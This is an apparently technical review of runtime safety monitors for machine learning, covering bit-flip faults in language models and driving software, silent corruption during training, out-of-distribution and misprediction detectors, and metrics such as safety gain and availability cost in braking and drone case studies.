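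Most of these failures were crashes, typically because a flip had corrupted a memory address. In a separate experiment with 3,000 runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 cases in which the text changed without warning. If that is the total for all six models, the rate was 1.1 per cent. Crashes are easy to detect, so a runtime monitor is most useful for catching the few errors that change the text without warning.

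Silent changes occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of runs when a low-order bit was flipped, but in up to 24 per cent when bit 30 was flipped. In one case, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. The effect of an error also depended on the layer. In most cases, when a normalisation layer produced a wrong result, the model's final output was wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. For the output layer, which scores every possible next token, the figure exceeded 18 per cent in the smallest Qwen3 model.

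Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, either in an activation (a computation fault) or in a stored weight (a memory fault). They used 13 sets of questions to measure whether the models still solved their tasks. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on mathematics and programming.

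The timing of the flip explains much of the variation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models averaged 83.7 per cent accuracy without faults. Accuracy fell to 79.5 per cent when a computation fault occurred while the model was producing its first token, but stayed at 83.7 per cent when the fault came later, because the first token had already determined the answer. In programming tasks, memory faults did more damage than computation faults, since a corrupted weight affects every later token.

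Huang and colleagues found that errors in the early and middle layers tended to fade. In one model, accuracy on a set of science questions was 81.3 to 82.2 per cent after flips in the first 29 blocks of layers and about 80.3 per cent after flips in the last three. Chai and colleagues found the reverse in the larger Llama model, where the first layer was by far the most vulnerable. The two teams used different models and fault models, so neither result alone justifies protecting only the first or last layers of a new model.

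A fall in accuracy also understates how often the answers change. If a flip makes one correct answer wrong and one wrong answer correct, accuracy stays the same. Huang and colleagues noticed that the DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault. This fails a user who reads only English, but it would not lower the score if the answer was still correct.

### Silent corruption during training

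An error during training can persist beyond the calculation in which it occurred, because each step adjusts the weights that later steps build on. Developers worry most about silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without an error signal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Meta, which attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to such corruption, and Google, which estimated that it occurred every week or two while Gemini was in training.

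Ma and colleagues studied real defects instead of injecting faults. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption, paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. The healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defective hardware. In some experiments, they repeatedly overwrote the defective machine's results with the correct ones to measure new errors without the accumulated effect of old ones.

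Three of the machines made no errors in the test of individual calculations, while on the worst one nearly 3 per cent of the values from the attention layers were wrong. Some values were wrong by huge factors. Yet the resulting noise in the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, never exceeded about 5 per cent of the gradient's size.

When the researchers let errors accumulate during initial training, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, stayed close to the loss on the healthy machine, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. This drift may not be a failure, since different weights can work equally well. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, gave similar performance on most of the defective machines. On others, the loss suddenly jumped, which in some cases ruined the weights completely.

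*TrainSDC* (2026) compares the largest change in loss after a fault with the change that remains at the end of training. Faults in computing a model's queries and keys, which determine the earlier tokens it attends to, had more persistent effects. Faults in several other parts caused larger changes in loss that faded sooner. A monitor that looks only for sudden jumps in loss could therefore react to errors that would have faded and miss some that do lasting damage.

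### Rates that are hard to compare

| Study | What the researchers corrupted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Results of GPU instructions in DriveAV | Hazard on the road | None in 2,400 runs |
| Jha and colleagues | The same | Wrong command to the car | 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Calculations in AlexNet, 32-bit floating point | Different top label | 0.38% |
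| Chai and colleagues | GPU registers running language models | Crash or any changed token | 21.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Activations or weights of language models | Wrong answer to a task | Average accuracy down by at most 5 points |

The gap in the table between language models and image classifiers partly reflects differences in what the studies counted, so it doesn't show that language models are 50 times as fragile. Chai and colleagues included crashes, which Li and colleagues' simulation of AlexNet left out, and counted every changed token, even if the new text meant the same. If 1.1 per cent is the right figure for silent changes, most of the gap disappears.

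The fault model matters just as much. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of protection for language models, assumes that error correction protects the memory and that permanent faults are easy to detect. It therefore injects only temporary calculation errors, in the higher bits, where they do the most damage. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that most earlier studies covered only temporary faults, although evidence from real training runs suggests that permanent or borderline defects also cause subtle errors. Permanent defects can also be hard to find in advance. Some of Ma and colleagues' machines had passed their checks and began to fail only after use in training.

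The number of flips can also differ greatly between experiments. The tool in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lets users choose either a fixed number of flips or a rate per bit. At one flip per billion bits, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would receive about 112 flips. This is a much harsher test than most of the experiments above, which inject a single flip.

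### Nine seconds in sixteen minutes

An average rate can also hide a few situations in which errors are very dangerous. The three Apollo scenarios contained 7,200 scenes, or 16 minutes of driving, and all 460 hazards came from faults in 68 of those scenes, or about nine seconds. With 41 types of fault, there were 2,788 possible injections in the 68 scenes, and about one in six led to a hazard, roughly 100 times the average rate for the whole drive.

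In some of these critical scenes, the software had just registered a pedestrian or the car was beginning to brake. In others, the car was in a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow, so it depended on the lane markings. One of the three scenarios had no critical scenes because the other vehicles stayed in a different lane. A tester who used only that scenario could have concluded that single errors were harmless.

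If errors were spread evenly over the drive and across the 41 types, a monitor that stopped the car at every wrong output would make about 640 stops for each hazard it prevented. If it did so only in the 68 critical scenes, it would make about six stops per hazard prevented, provided it could recognise those scenes in time.

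## Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

Researchers who inject faults can compare each run with a golden run, which is a reference run without injected faults, but a car on the road has no such reference. If its neural network labels a cyclist as a traffic cone while working exactly as trained, a second run on healthy hardware would produce the same label.

Engineers can check ordinary software against its specification, but a learned model has no complete one. Developers often use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify, such as recognizing a pedestrian from pixels, and supply examples instead. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) discusses an emergency braking system. A laser scanner can detect an object ahead but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle, and stopping for every object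 would make the car much less useful. The camera's pixels contain the missing information, but no simple rule extracts it. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) points out that the correct label is not available during operation either.

A monitor therefore needs a measurable substitute signal that tends to accompany wrong predictions. The signal can come from the network's input, internal activations or output.

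### Reading the input

A monitor can use simple image statistics to detect unfamiliar inputs. One monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges, and raised an alarm if any of the four was more extreme than in nearly all the training images. Such a monitor can detect poor lighting or a damaged sensor, but it would probably miss a new kind of object in a normally lit scene.

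An autoencoder has a better chance of noticing the new object. This is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The monitor works as follows:

1. Engineers train the autoencoder on the images they used to train the main network, so it becomes good at rebuilding images of that kind.
2. They choose a threshold, such as the reconstruction error that 99 per cent of ordinary images stay below.
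3. During operation, the autoencoder rebuilds each new image x as x̂, and the monitor adds up the squared differences between their pixels: e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².
4. The monitor raises an alarm if e(x) exceeds the threshold.

This monitor acts before any error has occurred, but it cannot detect whether the network has a weakness that the image would activate. Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. The autoencoder could therefore rebuild an image well when the main network misreads it, or badly when the main network reads it correctly.

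### Reading the activations

A monitor can get closer to the network by reading its activations. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built one that records only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off:

1. After training, they ran the training images through the network again. For each correctly classified image, they recorded the on-off pattern of a layer near the output as a string of ones and zeros.
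2. They stored the strings separately for each class.
3. They chose a tolerance, γ, for the number of neurons that may differ. With γ = 1, the stored string 0111 also covers 0110, but not 0100.
4. For a new image, the monitor compares the string with those stored for the class that the network has predicted. It raises an alarm if none of them is within the tolerance.

They tested it on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs, where they monitored only the class "stop sign".

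| Task | γ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms where the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A higher tolerance made each alarm more informative but made the monitor miss more mistakes. The digit network mislabelled 1.19 per cent of the images. The figures in the table imply that the monitor detected about 69 per cent of these mistakes with γ = 0 and 16 per cent with γ = 2.

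Cheng and colleagues stress that every alarm is genuine, because the pattern did not occur in training. Yet with γ = 0, about nine in ten alarms concerned images that the network had labelled correctly. Nobody has specified the correct state of a hidden layer, so the monitor cannot check whether an unusual pattern is incorrect. A new pattern may be how the network correctly processes a new image, and the network can also give a wrong answer when the pattern is familiar.

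Another common method uses the activations' actual values. Engineers calculate the average activations for each class and measure how far a new image lies from the nearest average, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for input x, and μ_c is the average list for class c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each activation normally varies and how the activations vary together. It makes a deviation count for more when the activation is usually stable. Suppose two activations vary independently and the new image is 3 units from the average on both. An activation with a standard deviation of 3 adds (3/3)² = 1 to the distance, while one with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds (3/0.5)² = 36.

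The Mahalanobis distance can only reflect features that the network has learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped heavily. Given one random dog and one random familiar image, the distance would rank the dog as more unusual only 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

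*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a third approach, which records the range of each neuron's values. Ranges are useful against bit flips, because harmful flips usually produce very large numbers. But when the hardware works correctly and the network mistakes a cyclist for a cone, every activation may be within its normal range.

### Reading the output

A classifier's last layer gives each class k a score, z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

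p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these numbers is the softmax confidence, and the simplest output monitor raises an alarm when it is low. Ferreira and colleagues warn that softmax only rescales the scores and often gives overconfident results, even though the confidence looks like a probability of being right. A network trained to recognise only cats and dogs has to divide 100 per cent between those two classes even when the picture shows a horse.

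The energy score, log Σ_j exp(z_j), uses the same logits but depends on their overall level. If three classes have logits of 2, 0 and 0, the softmax confidence is 0.79 and the energy score is 2.24. If the logits are 12, 10 and 10, the confidence is still 0.79, but the energy score is 12.24. A monitor can treat a low energy score as a sign that the image does not closely resemble any class, even if one class has a much higher logit than the others.

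Other monitors compare predictions over time. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that looks for flickering, in which an object appears, disappears and reappears in successive video frames. The switching labels for Elaine Herzberg in Tempe would have been a similar signal. When a network calls the same object a vehicle in one frame and a bicycle in the next, at least one label must be wrong. The alarm therefore proves that a prediction was wrong, as long as the monitor has correctly matched the object across frames. An unusual activation or low confidence cannot prove this. However, a network that makes the same mistake in every frame will not trigger the alarm.

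Engineers can also train a second network to predict when the first will be wrong, using examples of its past successes and failures. Rahman and colleagues describe several such systems for robots and drones. This method targets wrong predictions directly, but it needs examples of failures, and future failures may not resemble them.

| Signal | What it observes in the chain | What an alarm establishes |
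|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The input, before any error | The autoencoder rebuilt the image badly |
| Activation pattern or Mahalanobis distance | The internal state, where an error may or may not be present | The state is unlike those recorded in training |
| Softmax confidence or energy score | The output, where the network may have failed | The scores are close together or low |
| Consistency over time | Several outputs | At least one prediction was wrong |

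An output monitor can act before the brakes or steering respond to a wrong prediction, but it has less time than an input monitor.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Many researchers have judged these methods by how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that they should judge them by how well they detect wrong predictions. They call an input "out of model scope" if the network gets it wrong. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, the network's scope is the set

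D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

and an ideal monitor raises an alarm for every input outside this set and for no others. The set depends on the network. Two networks trained on the same images can make different mistakes, so they need different monitors, although the same inputs are unfamiliar to both.

One of their arguments is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. They brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The network labelled 93.7 per cent of the originals correctly, and 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent at three increasing levels of brightness. Someone has to choose the level at which the images count as unfamiliar, whereas anyone with the correct labels can count the wrong predictions.

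They also argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs would differ from detecting wrong predictions even if the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs were clear. A network can generalise, which means that it handles some unfamiliar inputs correctly, and rejecting them reduces availability without preventing any errors. It also gets some familiar inputs wrong, and a monitor that accepts everything familiar misses these errors.

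To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues used three image collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, three contained the familiar test images after they had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to mislead a network. They used each pairing with two types of network, DenseNet and ResNet, which made 54 scenarios.

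The researchers first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they could do because they knew which set each image came from. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector never rejected a correct prediction, because the network had no correct label to give. But it missed more than 7 per cent of the wrong predictions in most of these scenarios, because it accepted every mistake on a familiar image. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share of the wrong predictions and rejected many correct ones.

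The 7 per cent figure depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network labels 93.7 per cent of familiar images correctly, and half of 20,000 images belong to new classes. It makes 630 mistakes on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so the perfect detector misses about 6 per cent of all mistakes. If only 1 per cent of the images belong to new classes, it misses about 86 per cent. For a vehicle that mostly meets familiar situations, the benchmark therefore probably understates the share of mistakes missed.

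Next, they compared six real monitors. Four used the output: softmax confidence and the energy score, each with and without ReAct, which first clips the largest activations. The other two used activations: the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the activations recorded in training and raises an alarm for anything outside them. The researchers compared every pair across the 54 scenarios, once on detecting unfamiliar inputs and once on detecting wrong predictions.

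The monitors ranked differently when the target was wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly detected the largest share of wrong predictions, but it did not stand out in the same way on unfamiliar inputs. ReAct's advantage was also clearest on wrong predictions. A developer who chose a monitor by its score on unfamiliar inputs could therefore pick one that is worse at detecting mistakes. One limitation is that the researchers gave each scoring monitor the threshold with the best results, which an engineer would not know in advance.

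They also found that the monitor could easily be improved by building it without the training images that the network mislabels. One of their networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. Including such images makes the monitor treat the activations behind known mistakes as normal. Without them, a simple version of Outside-the-Box detected 77 per cent of wrong predictions instead of 75, and the share of its alarms that were justified barely changed. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar.

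### The same alarms counted in two ways

Invented counts for 1,000 images illustrate how much unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions can differ as targets for a monitor. Monitor A detects unfamiliar images perfectly, while Monitor B detects wrong predictions well but not perfectly.

| Type of image | Number | Alarms from A | Alarms from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right answer | 760 | 0 | 20 |
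| Familiar, wrong answer | 40 | 0 | 34 |
| Unfamiliar, right answer | 140 | 140 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar, wrong answer | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 120 |

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images detected | 100% | 33% |
| Alarms that concern unfamiliar images | 100% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions detected | 60% | 90% |
| Alarms that concern wrong predictions | 30% | 75% |

B is the better choice for stopping wrong predictions from reaching the brakes, at least if all wrong predictions are equally serious. It misses 10 of the 100 wrong predictions and rejects 30 correct ones, while A misses 40 and rejects 140. Yet on a benchmark for unfamiliar inputs, A would get a perfect score and B would score poorly.

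### Why unfamiliar inputs still matter

An engineer can fill in the table only by collecting and labelling unfamiliar images, and once the engineer has tested the network on them, its performance on them is known. A network that nobody has tested in fog might be right 70 per cent of the time there, or 10 per cent, and 95 per cent accuracy in clear weather is not evidence for either figure. Unfamiliar inputs are worth detecting because the network's test results don't apply to them, even if it handles many of them well.

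This also applies to monitor B. Its developers would normally set it up with familiar images, so its 90 per cent detection rate may not hold for other images. Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, observed this problem in a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They compared the monitor based on image statistics with one that draws boxes around the values in the network's last layer before the output. Their test set contained 2,212 synthetic images, which they also corrupted in various ways. Each figure below is a share of the images in its row.

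| Images | Network wrong | Image statistics: wrong predictions detected | Image statistics: right predictions rejected | Last layer: wrong predictions detected | Last layer: right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

On the uncorrupted images, the last-layer monitor was better than the monitor of image statistics, since it detected about as many wrong predictions and rejected fewer than half as many correct ones. The monitor of image statistics was hardly better than chance. It rejected 19.1 per cent of the images, and the network was wrong on about 21 per cent of those, compared with 20.2 per cent of all images.

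In heavy noise, the result was the opposite. The network was wrong on four out of five images, but the last-layer monitor detected only about 6 per cent of its mistakes. The monitor of image statistics rejected every image, which is sensible when the network is wrong so often. It also rejected nearly every image in heavy fog, although the network was right on about 71 per cent of them. Dario and colleagues accept these unnecessary rejections because they expect such corruption to be rare.

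Dario and colleagues recommend using several monitors in sequence. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the conditions the system was designed for, much as a monitor at Warsaw could have checked the tailwind limit. The second looks for unfamiliar images, and the third for signs of a wrong prediction. On the uncorrupted images, the three together detected 48 per cent of the wrong predictions but also rejected 39 per cent of the correct ones, which Dario and colleagues conclude leaves too little availability for a safety-critical system. They regard the monitors as complementary because the three together detected more mistakes than any one alone. This is weak evidence that they are complementary, because the same would be true of three monitors that rejected images at random.

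The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs is strongest when they belong to new classes. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with no label for dogs. The system cannot label the dog correctly, so a monitor that rejects its label loses no correct answer.

An alarm about an unfamiliar input does not have to stop the machine either. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers can treat frequent new activation patterns as a sign that conditions have changed and the network may need an update. For this, the monitor can record the image and let the car drive on, so even an alarm about a correct prediction is useful and causes little disruption.

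### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In more recent work, Li, Lu and colleagues question whether the usual methods can detect unfamiliar inputs at all. They argue that low softmax confidence means the network is unsure which label to choose, not that the image is unfamiliar. For instance, a network may be unsure about a familiar photograph because it shows both a desk and a chair. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Thresholds on confidence and similar output scores that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

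Results improved only slowly as models got larger. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of both groups, using features from a very large model pretrained on internet images, but it still could not separate the groups completely. In one experiment, training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images improved its detection of most kinds of new classes but reduced its accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should often try to make a network work in changed conditions instead of making it reject them.

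Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions together. Their ideal system accepts correct predictions on familiar images and rejects everything else. They measured success by F1, which is high only if a system accepts and correctly labels most of the familiar images and accepts little else. On ImageNet mixed with clearly different images, softmax confidence alone scored 79.05 out of 100, compared with 78.12 for the Mahalanobis distance and 76.20 for the energy score.

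They then combined softmax confidence with a second score, each with its own threshold. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised F1 only to 79.26. The benefit was clearer in the share of accepted predictions that were wrong, averaged over all levels of strictness. This share fell from 9.8 to 7.7 per cent with clearly different images, but only from 24.1 to 22.6 per cent with images that resembled the familiar ones.

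These results assume the best possible thresholds for the test images. In a more realistic trial with a smaller network, the researchers chose the thresholds using one collection of unfamiliar images and tested them on another. Softmax confidence scored 24.4, ReAct 24.9 and the two together 26.0. The combination would have scored 31.9 with ideal thresholds, so choosing the thresholds in advance lowered the result far more than adding a second score raised it.

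*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which more elaborate scores rarely detected wrong predictions better than softmax confidence and similar simple scores. It also cites a benchmark on medical images in which no single score was best in every setting.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why measures of unfamiliarity add so little. Shin and Kim found that distances between activations mostly reflect how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which softmax confidence already captures. But because confidence is a single number, a network with 768 features has 767 independent directions in which a small change to the features leaves confidence almost unchanged, so a wrong answer can have the same high confidence as a correct one.

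Their monitor, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most and compares the remainder with those of correctly classified training images with the label the network predicted. The resulting distance measures how unusual an image is for its predicted label, rather than how unusual it is overall. CANARY then combines this distance with softmax confidence. Across five networks and many kinds of changed images, it matched or outperformed softmax confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons.

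The gains were largest for weaker networks and for naturally occurring changes, such as unusual photographs and drawings of familiar objects. They were small where softmax confidence already worked well. CANARY improved the ranking of right and wrong predictions by 0.42 percentage points in one version of a network and by 0.08 points in another version whose confidence scores were more reliable.

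## Three monitors scored by errors caught and by harm avoided

A monitor can detect most of a network's wrong predictions and still prevent little harm, because some wrong predictions matter much more than others. A car that mistakes a speed limit of 30 for one of 20 drives too slowly, but a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit may enter a junction without stopping. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* to argue that a monitor's score should reflect the system it protects. They tested monitors for an image classifier, an emergency braking system and a drone, and scored each test in two ways.

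### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The method starts with two rewards for the state of the world, z, which includes the machine and its surroundings. The safety reward, r_S(z), is low if, for example, the car has just hit somebody. The mission reward, r_M(z), measures progress with the task. A prediction affects what happens later, so the evaluator adds up the rewards that follow it until the drive ends at time T:

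Safety return: R_S(x_t) = Σ r_S(z_k), for k = t+1 to T

Mission return: R_M(x_t) = Σ r_M(z_k), for k = t+1 to T

Here x_t is the sensor input at time t. The evaluator compares these returns for three versions of the system: the model alone (f), the model with its monitor (f, m), and an imaginary model that is always right (f*). Each measure is an average over the inputs that the system is likely to receive.

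| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain (SG) | mean of R_S(f, m) − R_S(f) | Hazard that the monitor removes |
| Residual hazard (RH) | mean of R_S(f*) − R_S(f, m) | Hazard that remains despite the monitor |
| Availability cost (AC) | mean of R_M(f) − R_M(f, m) | Useful work lost because of the monitor |

When the first two are added together, the term for the monitored system cancels out:

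SG + RH = mean of R_S(f*) − R_S(f)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model, which is the same whichever monitor the engineers choose. Suppose 20 of 100 drives end in a crash without a monitor, 5 do with one, and none would with a perfect model. If a drive scores 0 when it ends in a crash and 1 otherwise, the safety gain is 0.15 and the residual hazard is 0.05, for a total of 0.20. A monitor that causes crashes can have a negative safety gain, and its residual hazard is then larger than the hazard of the model alone.

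Guerin and colleagues assume that the rest of the system behaves as well as possible whenever the model is right. Uber's software violated this assumption in Tempe, where it suppressed braking for a second after detecting an emergency. Residual hazard covers only the harm that a perfect model would have prevented, so a badly designed car could have a residual hazard of zero and still be dangerous.

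Nobody can calculate the exact returns, because that would require a complete model of the world and the right answer for every input. Evaluators therefore use a labelled test set and a simplified rule for the returns, and their choice of rule can change how they judge a monitor.

### An image classifier

For the first test, Guerin and colleagues trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and it labelled 79 per cent of the test images correctly. They then altered the brightness of the 10,000 test images. They built two monitors that reject an image if its features are unusual compared with those of the training images. One monitor used features from the network, and the other used features from a separate autoencoder. They set each monitor's threshold to reject 30 per cent of the training images.

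The first scoring counted wrong predictions. The safety return was 0 if the network was wrong and the monitor accepted the image, and 1 otherwise. The mission return was 0 if the network was right and the monitor rejected the image, and 1 otherwise. The safety gain is therefore the share of all images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. The last two columns follow from the first three.

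| Source of features | SG | RH | AC | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The classifier-based monitor rejected right and wrong predictions equally often, so it did no better than rejecting images at random. Its availability cost was lower only because it rejected fewer images. The autoencoder-based monitor was somewhat better than chance, but it rejected nearly half of the correct predictions.

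The second scoring counted images with altered brightness instead of wrong predictions. By this measure, the autoencoder-based monitor had a much higher safety gain than the other one. However, this scoring does not account for whether the network's answers were right. The same four researchers, Guérin and colleagues, also criticise this weakness in benchmarks for unfamiliar inputs.

### An emergency brake in 53 simulated drives

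The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, because a collection of photographs contains no accidents. A car drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A neural network processes the camera image, and the car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead.

The researchers ran this scene 53 times, for up to 220 frames each, with 12 kinds of image disturbance, including smoke, sun flare, rain and missing blocks of pixels. The monitor raised an alarm, which stopped the car, whenever the image had too little contrast or a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

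They first scored each frame separately, as with the classifier. A frame counted as wrong if the network missed an object or detected one that was not there. They then scored what happened to the car, giving it a mission reward of 1 for each frame in which it was moving and a safety reward of −1 for each frame in which it was colliding with the pedestrian.

| What the scoring counts | SG | RH | AC |
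|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when scored by errors caught. The network was wrong in about 25 per cent of frames, and the monitor detected about three-quarters of these errors while rejecting only about 9 per cent of the correct frames. It looks poor when scored by harm avoided. Without the monitor, eight of the 53 drives (15 per cent) ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced availability by 80 per cent.

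Availability fell so far because a single alarm ended the drive. Frame-by-frame scoring counts a false alarm as an error in one frame, but the car lost every frame that would have followed. Even if false alarms occurred independently in only 1 frame out of 1,000, they would stop about a fifth of 220-frame drives. At 1 in 100, they would stop nearly nine in ten.

Alarms about real errors also reduce driving time. Under the first scoring, a monitor gets no penalty for stopping the car when the network is wrong, even if the network has only missed someone on the pavement who doesn't intend to cross. Under the second, the car loses the rest of its drive whether or not the error was dangerous.

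Four accidents still happened even though the monitor detected three-quarters of the errors. The car in this simulation stops instantly, so one alarm at any time before a collision should have been enough to prevent it. The monitor must therefore have raised no alarm before the impact in those four drives. Its misses were concentrated in particular drives, so its high average detection rate did not prevent these accidents.

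The four prevented accidents do not prove that the monitor detected danger either, because a false alarm in the first second of a drive also prevents any later collision by stopping the car. Stopping a random 80 per cent of the drives at the start would reduce availability no more than the monitor did, and on average it would prevent about six of the eight accidents. With so few accidents, the difference may be due to chance, but these results give no reason to prefer the monitor to random stopping.

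### A drone with few places to land

The third system chooses an emergency landing place for a drone that has lost track of its position. It works in four steps:

1. The drone takes a picture and reduces its resolution.
2. A network labels every pixel as building, road, car, tree, low vegetation, human or background.
3. The software looks for circular zones without any road or building pixels and ranks them by how dangerous their contents are.
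4. The monitor examines each zone again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a road or building there.

If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

The researchers used 70 aerial images and five altered versions of each, which made 420. They left out availability cost because the drone's mission is already over and the only aim is to protect people. The first scoring checked whether the monitor rejected dangerous zones. The second looked at the place where the drone would actually land. A zone scored 0 if it really contained any road or building. Otherwise, it scored

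κ + (1 − κ)(1 − h)

where h is the average hazard of its contents, from 0 to 1, and κ sets the gap between the worst acceptable zone and a forbidden one.

| What the scoring counts | SG | RH |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 |

The gap exists mainly because the first scoring ignores false alarms. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the best zone is a meadow with a hazard of 0.2, which scores 0.9. If the monitor wrongly rejects the meadow, the drone may choose a zone with a hazard of 0.6, which scores 0.7. If there is no other zone, the drone may come down by parachute on a road, which scores 0. Guerin and colleagues note that the safety gain can be negative when the monitor rejects good options.

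A false alarm reduces the car's driving time, but it makes the drone less safe, because the drone has to land somewhere and rejecting one place means accepting another. Ariane 5 had the same problem, because shutting down a unit left the rocket without the orientation data it needed.

### Comparing scores on different scales

The drone monitor's safety gain fell from 0.805 on the first scoring to 0.108 on the second, but the first figure counts rejected zones and the second is an average change in a landing score. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the monitor was seven times worse on the second scoring. Dividing the safety gain by the total hazard allows a fairer comparison, because it gives the share of the hazard that the monitor removed.

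| System | What the scoring counts | Total hazard (SG + RH) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | Detection errors | 0.247 | 76% |
| Emergency brake | Accidents | 0.150 | 50% |
| Drone | Dangerous zones | 1.000 | 81% |
| Drone | Zone finally chosen | 0.320 | 34% |

Both monitors still do worse when the scoring counts consequences, but the drop is much smaller than in the raw figures. The brake's drop could easily be due to chance. The brake prevented four of eight accidents, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 16 to 84 per cent, which includes the 76 per cent from the first scoring.

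The tests also made simplifications that bias the results in both directions. The car braked instantly, which favours the monitor because a real car needs time and distance to stop. The safety reward counted only collisions with the pedestrian, so a rear-end crash after a needless stop would not have counted. However, ending the drive after one alarm makes the monitor look worse than it might be in practice, where a car could slow down, check again and continue. Guerin and colleagues chose simple monitors to demonstrate their measures, not to find the best design. Their results are therefore good evidence that the choice of scoring matters, but weak evidence about how well monitors can work.

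The returns also depend on what the evaluator chooses to include. In the braking test, a pedestrian stepped out in every drive. Pedestrians rarely do this on real roads, so the safety gain per drive would be much smaller there, while the monitor could still stop the car for harmless disturbances. There is also no built-in way to weigh safety against availability, so someone has to decide how many lost journeys are worth one prevented accident.

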